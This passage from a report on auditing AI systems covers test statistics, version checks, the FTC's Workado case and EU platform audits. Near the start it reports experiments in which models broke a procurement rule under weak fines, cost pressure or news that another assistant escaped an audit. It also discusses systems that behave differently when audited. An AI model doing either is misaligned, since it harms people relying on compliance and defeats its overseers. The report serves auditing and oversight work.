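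When the instructions simply stated that the regulation required a certified supplier, ten of the twelve models chose one every time. The next table shows how often four of the models chose a certified supplier under other conditions, as a percentage of trials.

| Model | Firm rule, no fine mentioned | Firm rule, small and unlikely fine | Rule mentioned but not spelled out, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
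| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 48 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 |

Mentioning a weak penalty led some models to weigh the penalty against the benefit of breaking the rule. A manager's request to save money, news that another assistant had escaped an audit, and pressure from employees also caused many failures. Across the conditions, compliance ranged from 43.5 per cent for the worst model to 89.5 per cent for the best. These are not rates of lawbreaking, because one version of the instructions said the rule was not mandatory. Most of the models were open-weight ones that a company might run itself, rather than the strongest available.

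For an auditor, the instructions matter more than the averages. Gemini 3 Flash would have received full marks on a test that stated the rule in one clean sentence. If the real instructions also mention the fine, and real managers ask for savings, the test has to include both. Okamoto and colleagues found that neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would give way, so a company has to test the model it chooses in its own setting.

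In 96 per cent of the more than 6,000 violations, the model mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning before breaking it. An auditor who can read that reasoning in the logs could search for such cases, but would miss between 1.6 and 7.4 per cent of violations, depending on the model.

### What each access level lets an auditor confirm

How far an auditor can check any of this depends on the access level.

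| Access level | What the auditor sees | What it can confirm | What it can't confirm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the auditor's own requests | How the system treats those requests, by that route, on that day | Which version answered |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as instructions, settings or confidence scores | Whether the visible parts match those in the test | Whether the hidden parts match |
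| White-box | The model's weights and internal activity | Whether two copies of the model are identical, and which internal signals accompany a behaviour | Which copy the public uses |
| Outside-the-box | Code, data, logs, documents and internal test results | What the company recorded about versions, changes and retests | Whether the records are true and complete |

Seth and Sankarapu rank outside-the-box access above black-box but below grey-box and white-box. That order makes sense for claims about what a model has learned, but less sense for checking whether residents get the tested version. An auditor could study the weights without finding out which copy the website runs. A change log and a few conversations through the website would be more useful for that.

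### Checking the public version

A company can make its system behave differently for auditors than for other users, so auditors should not rely only on tests that the company has arranged.

The simplest safeguard is to test without notice through ordinary accounts. The auditor uses the benefits chatbot as a resident would, on different days and devices, and repeats questions from the arranged test. Suppose the chatbot wrongly refused 14 of 1,000 eligible applicants in the arranged test but wrongly refuses 38 of 1,000 through ordinary accounts. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The cause could be an update, an overloaded server or bad faith, so the company should have to explain it. The contract should permit these tests in advance and require that invented applicants be kept out of the real queue for housing support.

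Testing this way is slow. De la Fuente and colleagues had to do something similar for Meta's chatbot because Meta offered no comparable developer interface. They opened clean accounts, typed in every question by hand and reset the chatbot's memory after each one, but could not be sure the reset had fully worked.

Logs let an auditor compare the live chatbot with the test copy on real requests. The auditor, not the company, picks 1,000 past conversations at random, removes personal details and runs the same messages through the test copy. If caseworkers find 41 wrong refusals in the live answers and 13 in the copy's answers, harder cases can't explain the difference, because both versions received the same messages. This works best when residents sent a single message, since in longer conversations their later messages depend on the chatbot's earlier answers.

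Such a comparison is reliable only if the logs are complete. Article 26 of the AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, but those logs can still have gaps. To check for gaps, the auditor can hold 50 unannounced conversations with the system, note the time and wording of each, and then search the log for them. If only 42 appear, the log is incomplete, and a random sample from it may not represent what residents received.

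Proof of version directly links the tested system to the live one. At the time of the test, the company calculates a hash for each part it controls: the instructions, filter, settings and document store. The live system then records hashes of the same parts with every answer, and the auditor checks that they match. Matching hashes show that the files are identical, provided that the live system calculates them from the files it is using. Secure hardware can strengthen this evidence by signing a statement of which software it is running.

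The language model is harder to check, because the software company rents it from a developer and never sees the weights. The company can log the version name that the developer reports, but it has to trust the developer that the name is accurate. It could ask for a contract that fixes the version and requires notice of any change. It could also rerun its fixed questions every night, which would reveal a large change in behaviour even if the name stayed the same.

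## How many tests does a claim need?

Matching versions only show that the auditor tested the right chatbot. How much the result proves also depends on the number of tests. In one of the company's robustness tests, engineers interfered with the store of benefit rules during 300 conversations, and the chatbot was never supposed to give a verdict on eligibility. Even if it passed all 300, that wouldn't establish that it never gives a verdict under these conditions, because a chatbot that fails once in 1,000 conversations would also pass all 300 about three times in four.

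To find out how high the failure rate could be, let p be the chance of a failure in each conversation and assume that the conversations are independent. The chance of n conversations without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, set this chance equal to 0.05 and solved for p, which gives the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval:

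upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It also applies to small medical trials in which no side effects are seen. For 300 conversations without a failure, the bound is about 1 per cent.

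Solving the same equation for n gives the number of clean tests a claim needs. The last column shows how many tests the company needs if it decides in advance to tolerate one failure.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Tests with no failures | Tests with at most one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Failure rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Failure rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

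Allowing no failures keeps testing short, but it rejects many good systems. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent is well within a 1 per cent limit, but would get through 299 tests without a failure only 22 per cent of the time. The company can't solve this by planning 299 tests and continuing to 473 if one fails. That would give it two chances to pass, and a chatbot that fails exactly 1 per cent of the time would pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5.

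The bound also applies only to the set of tests as a whole. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, notes that the rule of three can be applied to subgroups separately. If 30 of the 299 clean conversations were in Spanish, the failure rate in Spanish could be almost 10 per cent.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared eight published test suites with these figures. Seven have enough prompts to support a claim of 1 per cent, but even the largest, with 2,100 prompts, has too few to support a claim of 0.1 per cent. Kaur objects to the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and the arithmetic supports that objection for common failures.

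### What can 50 reviews a day detect?

The company with the advisory chatbot reviewed 50 of its 12,000 daily answers, or 0.4 per cent. Paul and Nandy had their program calculate the review rate needed to detect a 5 per cent deviation in quality with 95 per cent confidence, and it flagged 0.4 per cent as "far short". They don't report the required rate, and the verdict could be right or wrong depending on what "detect" means.

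| What the company wants from the reviews | Reviews needed |
|---|---|
| A 95% chance of including at least one faulty answer, if 5% are faulty | 59 |
| An 80% chance of noticing that the fault rate has risen from 5% to 10% | About 150 |
| An estimate of the fault rate to within 5 percentage points | 385 |

If 5 per cent of answers are faulty, 50 random reviews have a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92 per cent chance of including at least one, which is only just short of the target. For an estimate, the usual formula is

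n = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) / 0.05²

where r is the expected fault rate. It gives 385 when r is 0.5, the most demanding case, and 50 reviews are indeed far short of that. But if the company already has good reason to think the rate is near 5 per cent, the formula gives only 73. The program's verdict is therefore sound for one claim and doubtful for another.

The share of traffic reviewed is the wrong measure for any of these claims. If the chatbot answered 500 queries a day, 50 reviews would cover 10 per cent of them, but the chance of including a faulty answer would rise only from 92 to 93 per cent. A rule that required companies to review 1 per cent of answers would lead to far too few reviews at a small service and perhaps too many at a very large one.

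Reviewing for longer helps more. At 50 reviews a day, the company would have 400 after eight days, enough for the most demanding estimate if the fault rate stayed steady. The reviewers also have to recognise faults. If they miss a fifth of them, the chance of finding at least one in 50 reviews falls from 92 to 87 per cent.

### How uncertain is an impact ratio?

When a hiring tool selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the impact ratio is 0.8. With so few applicants, a slightly different group of people could easily have produced another figure. Statisticians usually calculate the margin of error on the logarithm of the ratio. If the tool selects a of n₁ women and b of n₂ men, the standard error is

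SE = √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂)

The standard error here is √0.025, or 0.158. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of ln 0.8 and converting back gives a 95 per cent interval from 0.59 to 1.09, so the tool might strongly favour men or slightly favour women. With 1,000 applicants of each sex and the same selection rates, the interval narrows to between 0.73 and 0.88, and with 10,000 of each to between 0.78 and 0.83. Even this last interval includes 0.8, so 20,000 applicants would not be enough to tell which side of the four-fifths threshold the tool is on.

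If the audit is a record of past decisions, 0.8 is exact, because it describes what happened to those 200 people. But any claim about how the tool will treat the next applicants needs the interval. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, makes the same distinction for benchmarks, between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider population needs a wider interval, and two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the population.

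### Who has to prove what?

An ordinary significance test assumes that the tool treats both groups alike, and rejects that assumption only if the data would be surprising were it true. With 40 of 100 in one group against 50 of 100 in the other, the p-value is 0.16, so the employer can report "no significant difference". With 400 of 1,000 against 500 of 1,000, the disparity is the same but the p-value is below 0.001, so an employer with more data fails. Paul and Nandy's test of advice to different users has this weakness, because a system passes if none of the test's eight measures differs significantly. A company that sent 50 queries instead of their 500 would be more likely to pass.

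*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that who bears the burden of proof depends on the auditor's starting assumption. An auditor who presumes compliance has to find enough evidence against it, while presuming a violation gives the provider a reason to supply data.

For small groups, the choice of approach can decide the result. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) calls the two approaches the optimist's and the pessimist's. Suppose a system must be right for at least 70 per cent of every group, and the test includes 20 members of one group. The optimist accepts the system if it is right for at least 11 of them, since that result is compatible with a true rate of 70 per cent, while the pessimist requires at least 18.

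An equivalence test is a practical form of the pessimist's approach. The auditor first declares a margin, the range of differences too small to matter, and then presumes the true difference lies outside it. Rejecting that presumption takes two one-sided tests, one for each end of the range (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*). Equivalently, the system passes if the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. Drug regulators use a margin of 0.80 to 1.25 for the ratio between two versions of a medicine.

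*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) proposes equivalence tests for audits, with a verdict of pass, fail or insufficient information. The next table applies the drug regulators' margin to invented selection results. An interval entirely outside the margin counts as a fail.

| Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio | Ordinary test | 90% interval | Equivalence test |
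|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.80 | Not significant | 0.62 to 1.04 | Insufficient information |
| 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 | Not significant | 0.79 to 1.26 | Insufficient information |
| 300 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.60 | Significant | 0.55 to 0.66 | Fail |
| 49,500 of 100,000 | 50,000 of 100,000 | 0.99 | Significant | 0.98 to 1.00 | Pass |

The ordinary test clears the small samples and flags a trivial gap in the largest one. The equivalence test gives the employer a reason to collect more data, but it can require large samples. A tool that selects exactly half of each group needs about 350 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of passing, and one that selects a tenth needs about 3,100. Many employers will never have that many applicants, so a regulator would have to decide whether they may use the tool in the meantime. The margin also needs to be justified,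 because a company that chose 0.50 to 2.00 would pass easily. Tomek and colleagues want researchers to state the margin prominently and explain why they chose it.

Huang and Hooker tested quoted premiums from 34 Illinois car insurers for rating factors that act as stand-ins for race. The usual formula, which flagged none of the companies, treats two calculations as independent although both use the same prices. After correcting it, they found a statistically significant effect at all 34, but only 16 exceeded the threshold they had set for a difference large enough to matter. Because the data described postcode areas instead of individual customers, they present the result as an illustration, not as a finding about any insurer.

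### When 500 prompts are worth 135

All the sample sizes so far assume independent tests. In practice, testers often write a few templates and vary the details, so a system that fails on one version will probably fail on others. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 500 prompts from 50 templates and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the prompts carry about as much information as 135 independent ones. If the system passes them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 2.2 per cent instead of 0.6 per cent. Kaur treats this substitution as a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly for the final interval.

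Writing more prompts from the same templates barely helps. Writing 100 prompts for each of the 50 templates would give 5,000 prompts but raise the effective number only from 135 to 163. Spreading the original 500 prompts over 250 templates would raise the effective number to 385.

The effect can be large in real benchmarks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined results for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error, so the test gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions.

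Running one prompt ten times can expose erratic answers, but it doesn't amount to ten independent tests. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that every model it tested sometimes failed when given the same prompt repeatedly. When extra runs are expensive, an auditor can concentrate them on the prompts most likely to fail. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes using a short first round of tests to predict which prompts those are among the ones that haven't failed yet.

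A report has to state what it counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early chatbot. The card reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The card does not give the number of harmful answers, so a reader can estimate the share of prompts that lead to harmful answers but not the share of answers that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

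### Many comparisons and favourable prompts

If a system treats everyone alike and an auditor runs eight independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 per cent. Paul and Nandy use the Holm correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/8, the next below 0.05/7, and so on until one fails.

The correction protects the company from false alarms but makes real differences easier to miss. The auditor needs about 60 per cent more data to keep the same chance of finding a gap that has to meet the strictest corrected threshold. An auditor who applies the correction without enlarging the sample therefore makes the test more lenient. Equivalence tests don't need the correction if the system has to pass every comparison, because extra comparisons then make passing harder.

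Companies can also exploit chance by repeating a test and publishing only the best result. A chatbot that fails 5 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 59 prompts in a set. If its developer runs 20 such sets, the chance that it passes every prompt in at least one of them is 63 per cent. Researchers cited by Gerchick and colleagues call the equivalent in hiring audits "discrimination-hacking".

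No calculation on the published set can detect this. The auditor should choose the prompts, or at least draw them at random from a pool that the company didn't select, and should record every run. Kaur wants developers to register the kinds of harm, the sampling plan and the decision rule before testing, and independent bodies to keep some prompts secret.

### Checking every week

Continuous monitoring creates a similar problem. If an auditor tests a fair system on new data every week at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93 per cent. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) simulated auditors who tested a batch of results and, if they found no unfairness, collected another batch and tested again. In some cases the false alarm rate exceeded 50 per cent.

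Their alternative lets the auditor look after every result. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets that the system is unfair. After each pair of results, one from each group, the gambler's wealth changes by the factor

1 + λ × (result for group A − result for group B)

where a pass counts as 1 and a rejection as 0. The size of the bet, λ, may depend on earlier results but not on the next one. With λ = 0.3, the wealth grows by 30 per cent if only the person from group A passes, shrinks by 30 per cent if only the person from group B passes, and otherwise stays the same.

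If the system passes both groups at the same rate, gains and losses are equally likely and the expected wealth stays at £1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching £20 to 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check daily, stop as soon as the wealth reaches £20, and keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 1 in 20. The screening chatbot in the earlier example passed 45 per cent of first-language applicants and 27.5 per cent of the others, so this bet would typically need about 95 pairs. Chugg and colleagues' method adjusts λ automatically and can also respond when a fair system later becomes unfair.

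The basic version tests for any difference. To allow a tolerance, Chugg and colleagues subtract it from the difference before each bet and run two games, one for each direction. The number of results needed then grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance between the true gap and the tolerance, so halving that distance requires about four times as many. However, the test still starts from the assumption that the system is fair, and not yet having won enough from the bets to reject that assumption doesn't prove that the system complies.

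In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) developed a sequential test that can also accept a system as compliant. They tried it on models that predict whether people earn more than $50,000, allowing selection rates for men and women to differ by up to 5 percentage points. When the rates differed by 17 points, the auditor needed about 200 queries on average to find the violation. When they differed by 9 points, it needed about 2,400, and in at least a quarter of runs it reached no verdict within 4,000. Unlike the betting method, their stopping rule has no exact guarantee on error rates. But the results suggest that an audit budget should depend on how close the system is likely to be to the limit.

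### Failures that a larger sample will miss

A larger sample can't correct for prompts that don't represent real use. Suppose the benefits chatbot passes 2,995 tests in English, but 3 per cent of residents write in Somali and it fails on all their messages. The calculated upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent, but the rate in use is at least 3 per cent. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the prompts represent real attacks.

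Rare, severe failures are the other difficulty. By Kaur's figures, it would take almost 300,000 test prompts without a failure to support a claim that a failure occurs less than once in 100,000 answers. A set of 2,100 prompts would miss a failure that occurs at that rate 98 per cent of the time. Yet a chatbot that answers 12,000 queries a day would produce one about every eight days. This may be tolerable if the failure is a wrong office address, but not if it is instructions that help someone make a weapon.

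Extrapolating from milder failures is risky too. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) examined attempts to predict extreme results from the worst 5 per cent of observed results. With 2,000 prompts, that left 100 results, well below the paper's minimum of 500. A standard check of the statistical model's fit showed no problem, so an auditor relying on that check alone would have trusted the estimate.

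Skilled testers can sometimes provide stronger evidence than a larger set of prompts. Kaur gives the example of a team that would break an unsafe model 90 per cent of the time and an acceptable one 10 per cent of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 fixed prompts to get equally strong evidence for distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.05 per cent. But the team's whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts, because each attempt builds on the last. Someone must also measure the team's 90 per cent success rate by having it attack a model known to have the flaw. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them.

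## What evidence together shows that a requirement is met?

Passing even a long run of tests shows only how a system behaves in the conditions tested. Documents alone can't show how it behaves in other conditions, because a control can exist without working. TikTok, for example, tells users why it recommended a video. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only whether TikTok gives reasons would have found the control in place.

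### A detector advertised as 98 per cent accurate

A genuine test result can also mislead. The company Workado advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98.3 per cent accurate on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other systems. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, traced the source of that figure.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado used a free model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis. The students trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the figure Workado advertised came from their tests on academic text. Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing but never tested it on such text, although the students had done so and posted the results online.

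| What the students measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on academic text | 98.3% |
| Best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text | 74.5% |
| Share of AI-written non-academic text that the model detected | 53.2% |

In a press release of April 2025, the FTC compared "98 percent" with "53 percent" and called both of them accuracy, but the lower figure leaves out the texts that people wrote. The comparable figures, which include those texts, are 98.3 and 74.5 per cent, so the model was still wrong on at least one text in four. If the 74.5 and 53.2 per cent results came from one test with equal numbers of human-written and AI-written texts, the model correctly cleared about 96 per cent of the human writing (2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8). The FTC's comparison with a coin toss is therefore fair only for AI-written text.

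Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, final since 21 August 2025, bars it from making claims about how well such tools work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" each time it makes the claim. Qualified people must have produced the evidence objectively, using methods that their profession accepts. The company must also keep the test data, its reasons for choosing each metric, a record of how it separated the test data from the training data, and its reasons for thinking the test data suit the expected uses. Writing down those last reasons would have revealed the problem before the first advertisement ran. For five years after it last makes a claim, Workado must also keep any results or complaints that contradict the claim.

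The order doesn't require Workado to sell an accurate detector, or to let anyone else test it. Two advocacy groups asked for compulsory independent testing, but the FTC thought the other terms were adequate. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) had described a requirement that Workado post a statement of its evidence within a day of making a claim, but the final order doesn't include this requirement. Customers therefore depend on the FTC to inspect the records, which it can require Workado to hand over within ten days.

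### The evidence for one requirement

Judging whether a system meets a legal requirement takes similar evidence, and more of it, because the system has to keep working after the test. An auditor needs seven things:

- **A justified claim.** The company gives a reason for each part of it, including the pass mark. Workado's claim covered every kind of text, while its evidence covered one.
- **The identity of the system.** Records link the version that somebody tested to the version people use.
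- **Test results with their uncertainty.** These include the runs that went badly.
- **Proof that controls operated.** A policy that advisers review refusals is weak evidence. Dated reviews, in which advisers overturned some refusals, are much better.
- **Monitoring and complaints from use.** Few complaints are weak evidence by themselves, as with New York's hiring law.
- **Known failures.** For each one, the company records what it did about it, or why it decided to tolerate it.
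- **The auditor's independence and access.** The report states who paid, who chose the evidence and what the auditor could not see.

Extra evidence of one kind doesn't make up for missing evidence of another. For example, ten thousand more test cases wouldn't help if the company had tested the wrong version of the system.

### An assurance case for the benefits chatbot

A collection of evidence needs an argument to connect it to the requirement. An assurance case provides this argument by linking a top claim to sub-claims, and each sub-claim to evidence. It should also state what each link assumes and which objection would defeat it, so that critics know what to check.

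Suppose an auditor examines the benefits chatbot at the end of June. The top claim is that from March to June the chatbot was accurate enough for eligible residents to rely on when deciding whether to apply for housing support. The sub-claims use the pass mark from the earlier example (fewer than 3 per cent of eligible residents wrongly refused, and a correct, definite answer for at least 80 per cent). The results are invented.

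| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Objection that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pass mark is strict enough | Telephone advisers wrongly discouraged 4% of eligible callers | The office measured the advisers' errors properly | The 4% came from a handful of calls |
| Residents used a version that the company had tested | The hashes logged with each answer match those of tested versions | The log is complete | The auditor's own unannounced conversations are missing from it |
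| The chatbot passed | It wrongly refused 14 of 1,000 eligible people (95% interval 0.8% to 2.3%) and gave 861 a correct, definite answer | Past applicants resemble the residents who now ask | Many residents write in a language that the test left out |
| Changes to the rules did not make it worse | Dated results show a retest before each of nine updates | The test cases cover the rules that changed | An update went live untested |
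| Results in use agree with the test | In a random sample of live conversations from April, it wrongly refused 17 of 1,000 eligible residents | Caseworkers could establish who was eligible | Most of the 17 were members of one small group |
| The company has contained the known failure, misjudging irregular incomes | The chatbot refers these residents to advisers, who answered 117 of 120 within two days | The chatbot recognises an irregular income | It refuses people who call themselves delivery riders instead of referring them |

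The table has no row for the auditor's independence and access because they affect every row. For example, if the company chose which 1,000 live conversations the caseworkers read, accepting the fifth sub-claim requires trusting the company to have chosen a representative sample.

If all six sub-claims hold, the auditor can conclude that the requirement is met, at least on this reading of "appropriate" accuracy. Suppose the auditor then compares the release log with the test results and finds that the ninth update, on 2 June, went live without a retest, although the company had a written retesting procedure and had followed it eight times. The score is still 14 in 1,000, but it comes from testing the chatbot with older rules. The April sample doesn't show how the updated chatbot performs, because the caseworkers drew it before the update. The verdict becomes "met until 2 June, not determinable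 since".

The company can fill the gap in its evidence by running the 1,000 test cases on the current version. If the chatbot wrongly refuses 12 people, the auditor can again conclude that the requirement is met. If it wrongly refuses 47, the requirement is not met, and the office should write to residents whom the chatbot has turned away since 2 June. A result of 30 would be inconclusive, and the company would need to run more test cases.

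### How sure is the auditor?

Two auditors could both report that they are satisfied with the chatbot after doing very different amounts of work. Financial auditors deal with this by stating a level of assurance. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes two levels. For reasonable assurance, auditors need enough evidence to state that the information is materially correct. For limited assurance, they state only that they found no evidence of a material error. Annual accounts normally get reasonable assurance, while sustainability reports more often get limited assurance. An international standard, ISAE 3000, covers both levels for matters other than past financial information.

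For the benefits chatbot, the two conclusions might read:

- Reasonable assurance: "In our opinion, the chatbot wrongly refused fewer than 3 per cent of eligible residents between March and June."
- Limited assurance: "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the chatbot wrongly refused 3 per cent or more."

An auditor who reran 50 of the test cases and found no wrong refusals could honestly sign the second statement. But 50 clean results are compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8 per cent, almost twice the limit. Many residents would still read the statement as a pass. Seth and Sankarapu point to a long line of accounting research on the gap between what auditors can verify and what readers of accounts expect of them. A limited conclusion should therefore come with a plain description of the work behind it.

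Besides the level of assurance, which describes how thoroughly they looked, auditors give a verdict on what they found. Three verdicts are enough for most purposes if worded carefully: "met", "not met" and "not determinable". For the first two, the auditor should state the version, the period and the pass mark. For "not determinable", the auditor should state what evidence is missing and who could supply it, since otherwise the verdict is an easy way to avoid an awkward finding. "Not determinable" may be the only verdict an auditor can honestly give on a claim that a model has no hidden goal.

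The chatbot's company treats an inconclusive result as a failure, but the auditor should still report it as "not determinable". The company may have to keep the chatbot offline in either case, but it needs a better chatbot if the verdict is "not met" and may only need better evidence if the verdict is "not determinable".

### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU already requires outside audits with graded verdicts. Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The audits cover duties such as handling complaints, protecting children and managing "systemic risks" to society. For each duty, the auditor gives a conclusion of positive, positive with comments or negative, or withholds a conclusion. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search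 engine on 31 August 2026. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the audit duty now applies to ChatGPT's search function.

In the first round, in 2024, auditors examined 19 services, and every report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The second round covered 23 services, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Nineteen received a negative overall opinion, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, and the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive one. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

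Those totals make the platforms look worse than the detailed results do. Among conclusions on individual obligations, the negative share fell from 11 to 6 per cent between the two rounds, and the positive share rose from 72 to 79 per cent. A few failed obligations can evidently turn an overall opinion negative, so the detailed list is more informative. KPMG's percentages also need careful reading, because the positive, commented and negative shares add up to 100 and so leave out every obligation on which the auditor withheld a conclusion, and because KPMG audits some of these platforms itself.

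Auditors have not used the verdicts consistently. In the second round, X's auditor reached no negative conclusion on any single obligation but gave a negative opinion overall because the Commission had so many investigations open. For the same reason, the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. Someone comparing the three reports would think X had done worse, but the difference came partly from the auditors' choice of wording.

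Withheld conclusions have drawn the most criticism. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that in the first round AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received no conclusion on systemic-risk duties that the Commission was investigating. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, lists 14 provisions that the accounting firm EY skipped for Facebook. EY's reason was that the Commission might hold significant contrary evidence. That possibility limits what an auditor can know, but EY also wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully, so EY could have reported what it found and noted the open investigation. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows an auditor to skip these duties, and a second opinion would probably be most useful on them.

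Holznagel's other main objection is to the audit criteria. For Facebook, EY copied the text of the law into the space for audit criteria and added the management's own definition where one existed. Under their contract, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook's definition starts at seven infringements in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient, but found no case where EY questioned one of Facebook's definitions.

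Most of these audits aim for reasonable assurance, the higher level. Zornetta notes that such a demanding standard has rarely been applied to qualitative company systems, and that the EU's rules contain no benchmarks for it. As a result, an auditor can be highly confident that a platform meets a definition that the platform wrote itself and that may demand little.

The amount of testing is also disputed. Zornetta found that auditors relied mostly on samples of individual decisions and records, and less on checks of whether the platforms' controls were sound. Albert found that audits of systemic-risk duties, where there are few individual decisions to sample, consisted mainly of procedural checks. Both report that auditors worked largely from material the platforms supplied. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also stated that they gave no assurance on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms.

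In the first round of audits, FTI Consulting gave X negative conclusions on systemic-risk duties despite an open investigation, partly because X could not produce an assessment that it said existed. X declined to carry out the recommendations, then hired another firm, BDO, which withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation. Changing auditors is legal, and regular rotation can protect independence. But only two of the 19 services changed auditor between the rounds, and X already knew that BDO belonged to an industry group that advised withholding such conclusions. FTI's conclusions were also open to question. Zornetta notes that FTI judged X compliant on giving researchers access to public data, while the Commission preliminarily found that it was not.

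Better criteria may be starting to help. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that most companies in the third round compare their practices with these guidelines. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe alternatives. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Some reports from this round had not appeared by 1 December 2026, so it is too early for an overall count.

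### Can a good file defend a bad decision?

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system to be released. By the time they start, the company may have announced a launch date. Owotogbe and colleagues note that a breach of Article 15 of the AI Act can also bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The launch date and the possible fine both give the writers a reason to look for evidence that supports a decision already made. Workado did something similar when it advertised the one favourable result among several that the students had published.

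The same thing can happen in fields with much more experience of such files. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case, a structured set of claims and evidence, had become a paperwork exercise. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, so preparing the case did not lead them to look for the fault.

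This is a strong objection to relying on a file that only its authors have read. It is weaker against assurance cases in general, because a company without one can rationalise its decision just as easily and gives outsiders less to check. Three remedies make a self-serving file harder to write.

Outside challenge means somebody with no stake in the launch writes the objections. The city could pay a welfare charity to spend two weeks challenging the draft case for the benefits chatbot, and require the company to answer each objection in the file. A charity that helps delivery riders would probably think of those riders sooner than the software company would. For social media, Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors create simulated users, such as accounts that behave like children, and record which advertisements they receive. The platform does not select this evidence, although the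 results can depend on choices such as how long each session lasts.

Publication lets people contest choices they would otherwise never hear about. Despite the faults of the DSA reports, outsiders learned from them that Facebook starts counting at seven infringements. But publishing is not enough if few people can follow the documents. Scott and Jahangir describe them as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand", and their outlet has built a searchable library of them. A company might reasonably withhold the test cases so that nobody can tune the chatbot to them, but it has less reason to withhold the pass mark, the known failures or the objections it rejected.

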